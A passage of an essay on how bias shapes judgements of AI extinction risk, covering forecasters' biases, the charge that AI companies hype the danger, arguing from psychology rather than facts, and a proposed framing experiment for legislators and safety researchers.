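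These are reasonable suspicions, but Narayanan and Kapoor did not measure any of the effects. They say there are also reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, but leave those out because they think the burden of proof is on people who want restrictions. That is defensible in an argument about burden of proof. But showing whether the estimates are too high or too low overall would require comparing the size of the biases on each side. *Comparative Bias*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, makes a similar complaint about people who assume that others are biased against their view and never towards it.

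Vivid scenarios can mislead people too. *AI 2027* reached Vice President JD Vance, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Its detail could have left him too worried, as in the Linda problem, where added detail makes a description seem more likely. Joseph Carlsmith described the opposite risk in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He gave a probability to each premise of the case for danger and noted that adding premises could push the overall probability too low. He called his figures "unstable" and "subjective".

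Yudkowsky reports that he once claimed a 90% chance that people would develop AI between 2005 and 2025, with 2018 the most likely year. By 2008 he considered that statement "complete gibberish" and wondered where he had got the numbers.

### The charge of hype

Critics also accuse AI companies of playing up the risk of extinction for their own benefit. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, compares them with tobacco companies, which avoided regulation by demanding more research into the harm they were already doing. He argues that AI companies distract politicians from present harms by talking about future ones. In March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause in developing new language models, but none of them paused. That September European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the warning of extinction,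 and she later pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act.

This sequence fits his theory, but she may have had other reasons for weakening the law. Kayser-Bril himself thinks executives probably noticed that the story worked, rather than planning it together.

Kayser-Bril thinks companies use the danger to escape regulation, but White House adviser David Sacks suspects they use it to get the regulation they want. According to Ynet's *אחרי סוף השבוע המטורף*, Sacks wrote in September 2026 that companies that want to slow down should do so without asking permission, and that demanding a legal framework first could look like extortion. Kayser-Bril and Sacks may each be right about some companies. But if avoiding rules and asking for them both count as proof of self-interest, nothing a company does could count against the charge.

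Some companies have put caution ahead of their commercial interests. Ynet reports that OpenAI stopped much of its development work for two weeks in August, and that its head, Sam Altman, ruled out selling shares to the public in 2026. But OpenAI's software had just broken into another business, so the company had plenty of reasons to pause besides fear of catastrophe. Anthropic mentioned existential dangers in the prospectus for its own share sale, according to Mint's *AI race*. Such a warning is unlikely to help sell shares, but companies routinely disclose risks to investors to protect themselves from lawsuits.

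Employees are harder to accuse of hype. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. OpenAI later said it would not take back former employees' shares. Jon Benton, who left Anthropic shortly before Jacob Coxon did, also criticised the industry's approach to safety. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to help control the pace of automated AI development, according to AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026). Many signatories presumably still own shares that could lose value in a slowdown.

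Giving up money is good evidence of sincerity, but sincere people can be wrong. The argument is also older than the companies. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), the computer scientist Cal Newport, who rejects the argument, traces the idea of self-improving machines to the 1960s. Hype might explain why politicians hear so much about extinction, but it doesn't explain where the argument came from.

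### Psychology before facts

Explaining why someone holds a belief does not show that the belief is false. A campaigner who says a senator doubts the danger because she can't imagine it hasn't addressed whether she is right. The same is true of a senator who says researchers fear AI because they watched too many films. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* calls the takeover scenario a persistent trope of science fiction. That may be why the scenario feels familiar, but asteroid strikes are also common in films, and astronomers still estimate their odds.

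Newport makes a better kind of argument when he says that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence and that several major technical advances would have to come first. He may be wrong, but his opponents have to reply with facts about AI rather than a theory about why he believes this.

Yudkowsky himself warned against using research on bias this way. In *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People* (2007), he describes telling his mother that experts who say they are 99% confident are right only about 70% of the time. He added that she should be just as sceptical of her own views. She replied that this was great and she would use it all the time. An acquaintance of his learned that experts are overconfident, stopped trusting them, and relied instead on a complicated forecast of his own.

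The essay cites a 2006 study by the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge. Participants spent more effort attacking arguments they disliked than ones they liked, and politically knowledgeable people were more prone to this because they had more material for counterarguments. A list of biases adds to that material. Few people are free of every bias on it, so it supplies an objection to almost any opinion.

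Yudkowsky ended his 2008 chapter with the same concern. He wrote that any uncomfortable truth "will seem to match the pattern of at least one psychological error". He advised readers to find an opponent's factual mistakes first, and asked, "If there are no factual errors, then what matters the psychology?"

### A test for bias

Researchers can sometimes detect a bias without knowing the right answer. They keep the evidence the same, change something that should not matter, and see whether people's judgement changes. Sheffer and colleagues' framing experiment on politicians worked this way.

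A similar experiment could test how legislators respond to warnings about AI. Each would read a page about the Hugging Face break-in, followed by an anonymous expert's estimate of the risk. They would then estimate the chance that AI will kill at least 10 million people by 2050 and say whether developers should need approval before releasing a model. The researchers would randomly vary three details.

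| Detail | One version | Other version | Should it affect the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senator who circulated the page | Democrat | Republican | No |
| Wording of the expert's estimate | 5% chance of catastrophe | 95% chance of avoiding it | No |
| Size of the expert's estimate | 5% | 0.05% | Yes |

The third detail is needed because a legislator who ignored the page would look unbiased on the first two. The page should contain only facts about the break-in that both companies have confirmed, because a legislator who had to take the facts on trust could reasonably care which senator had sent them.

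With about 350 legislators, the researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point difference in support for approval. Recruiting that many could be hard, because very few of the state legislators Jacobson and colleagues contacted answered their survey.

Suppose Republicans gave an average estimate of 4% when a Republican had circulated the page and 1% when a Democrat had. The circulator's party would account for the three-point difference, but the experiment couldn't show which estimate was closer to the truth. Now suppose they gave 0.1% regardless of who had circulated the page or how the expert's estimate was worded, and went lower when the expert's figure was lower. The experiment would then have found no bias behind their doubt. The senior Democrat who distrusts extreme predictions could read a version of the page in which the expert is certain that AI is safe. If he distrusted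 that prediction too, he would at least be applying his rule consistently.

AI safety researchers should take the test as well, with one addition. Half could review a flawed study that concludes the danger is high, and the other half could review a study that has the same methods and flaw but concludes the danger is low. If they noticed the flaw more often in the reassuring study, they would be showing the same bias that some of them see in politicians.
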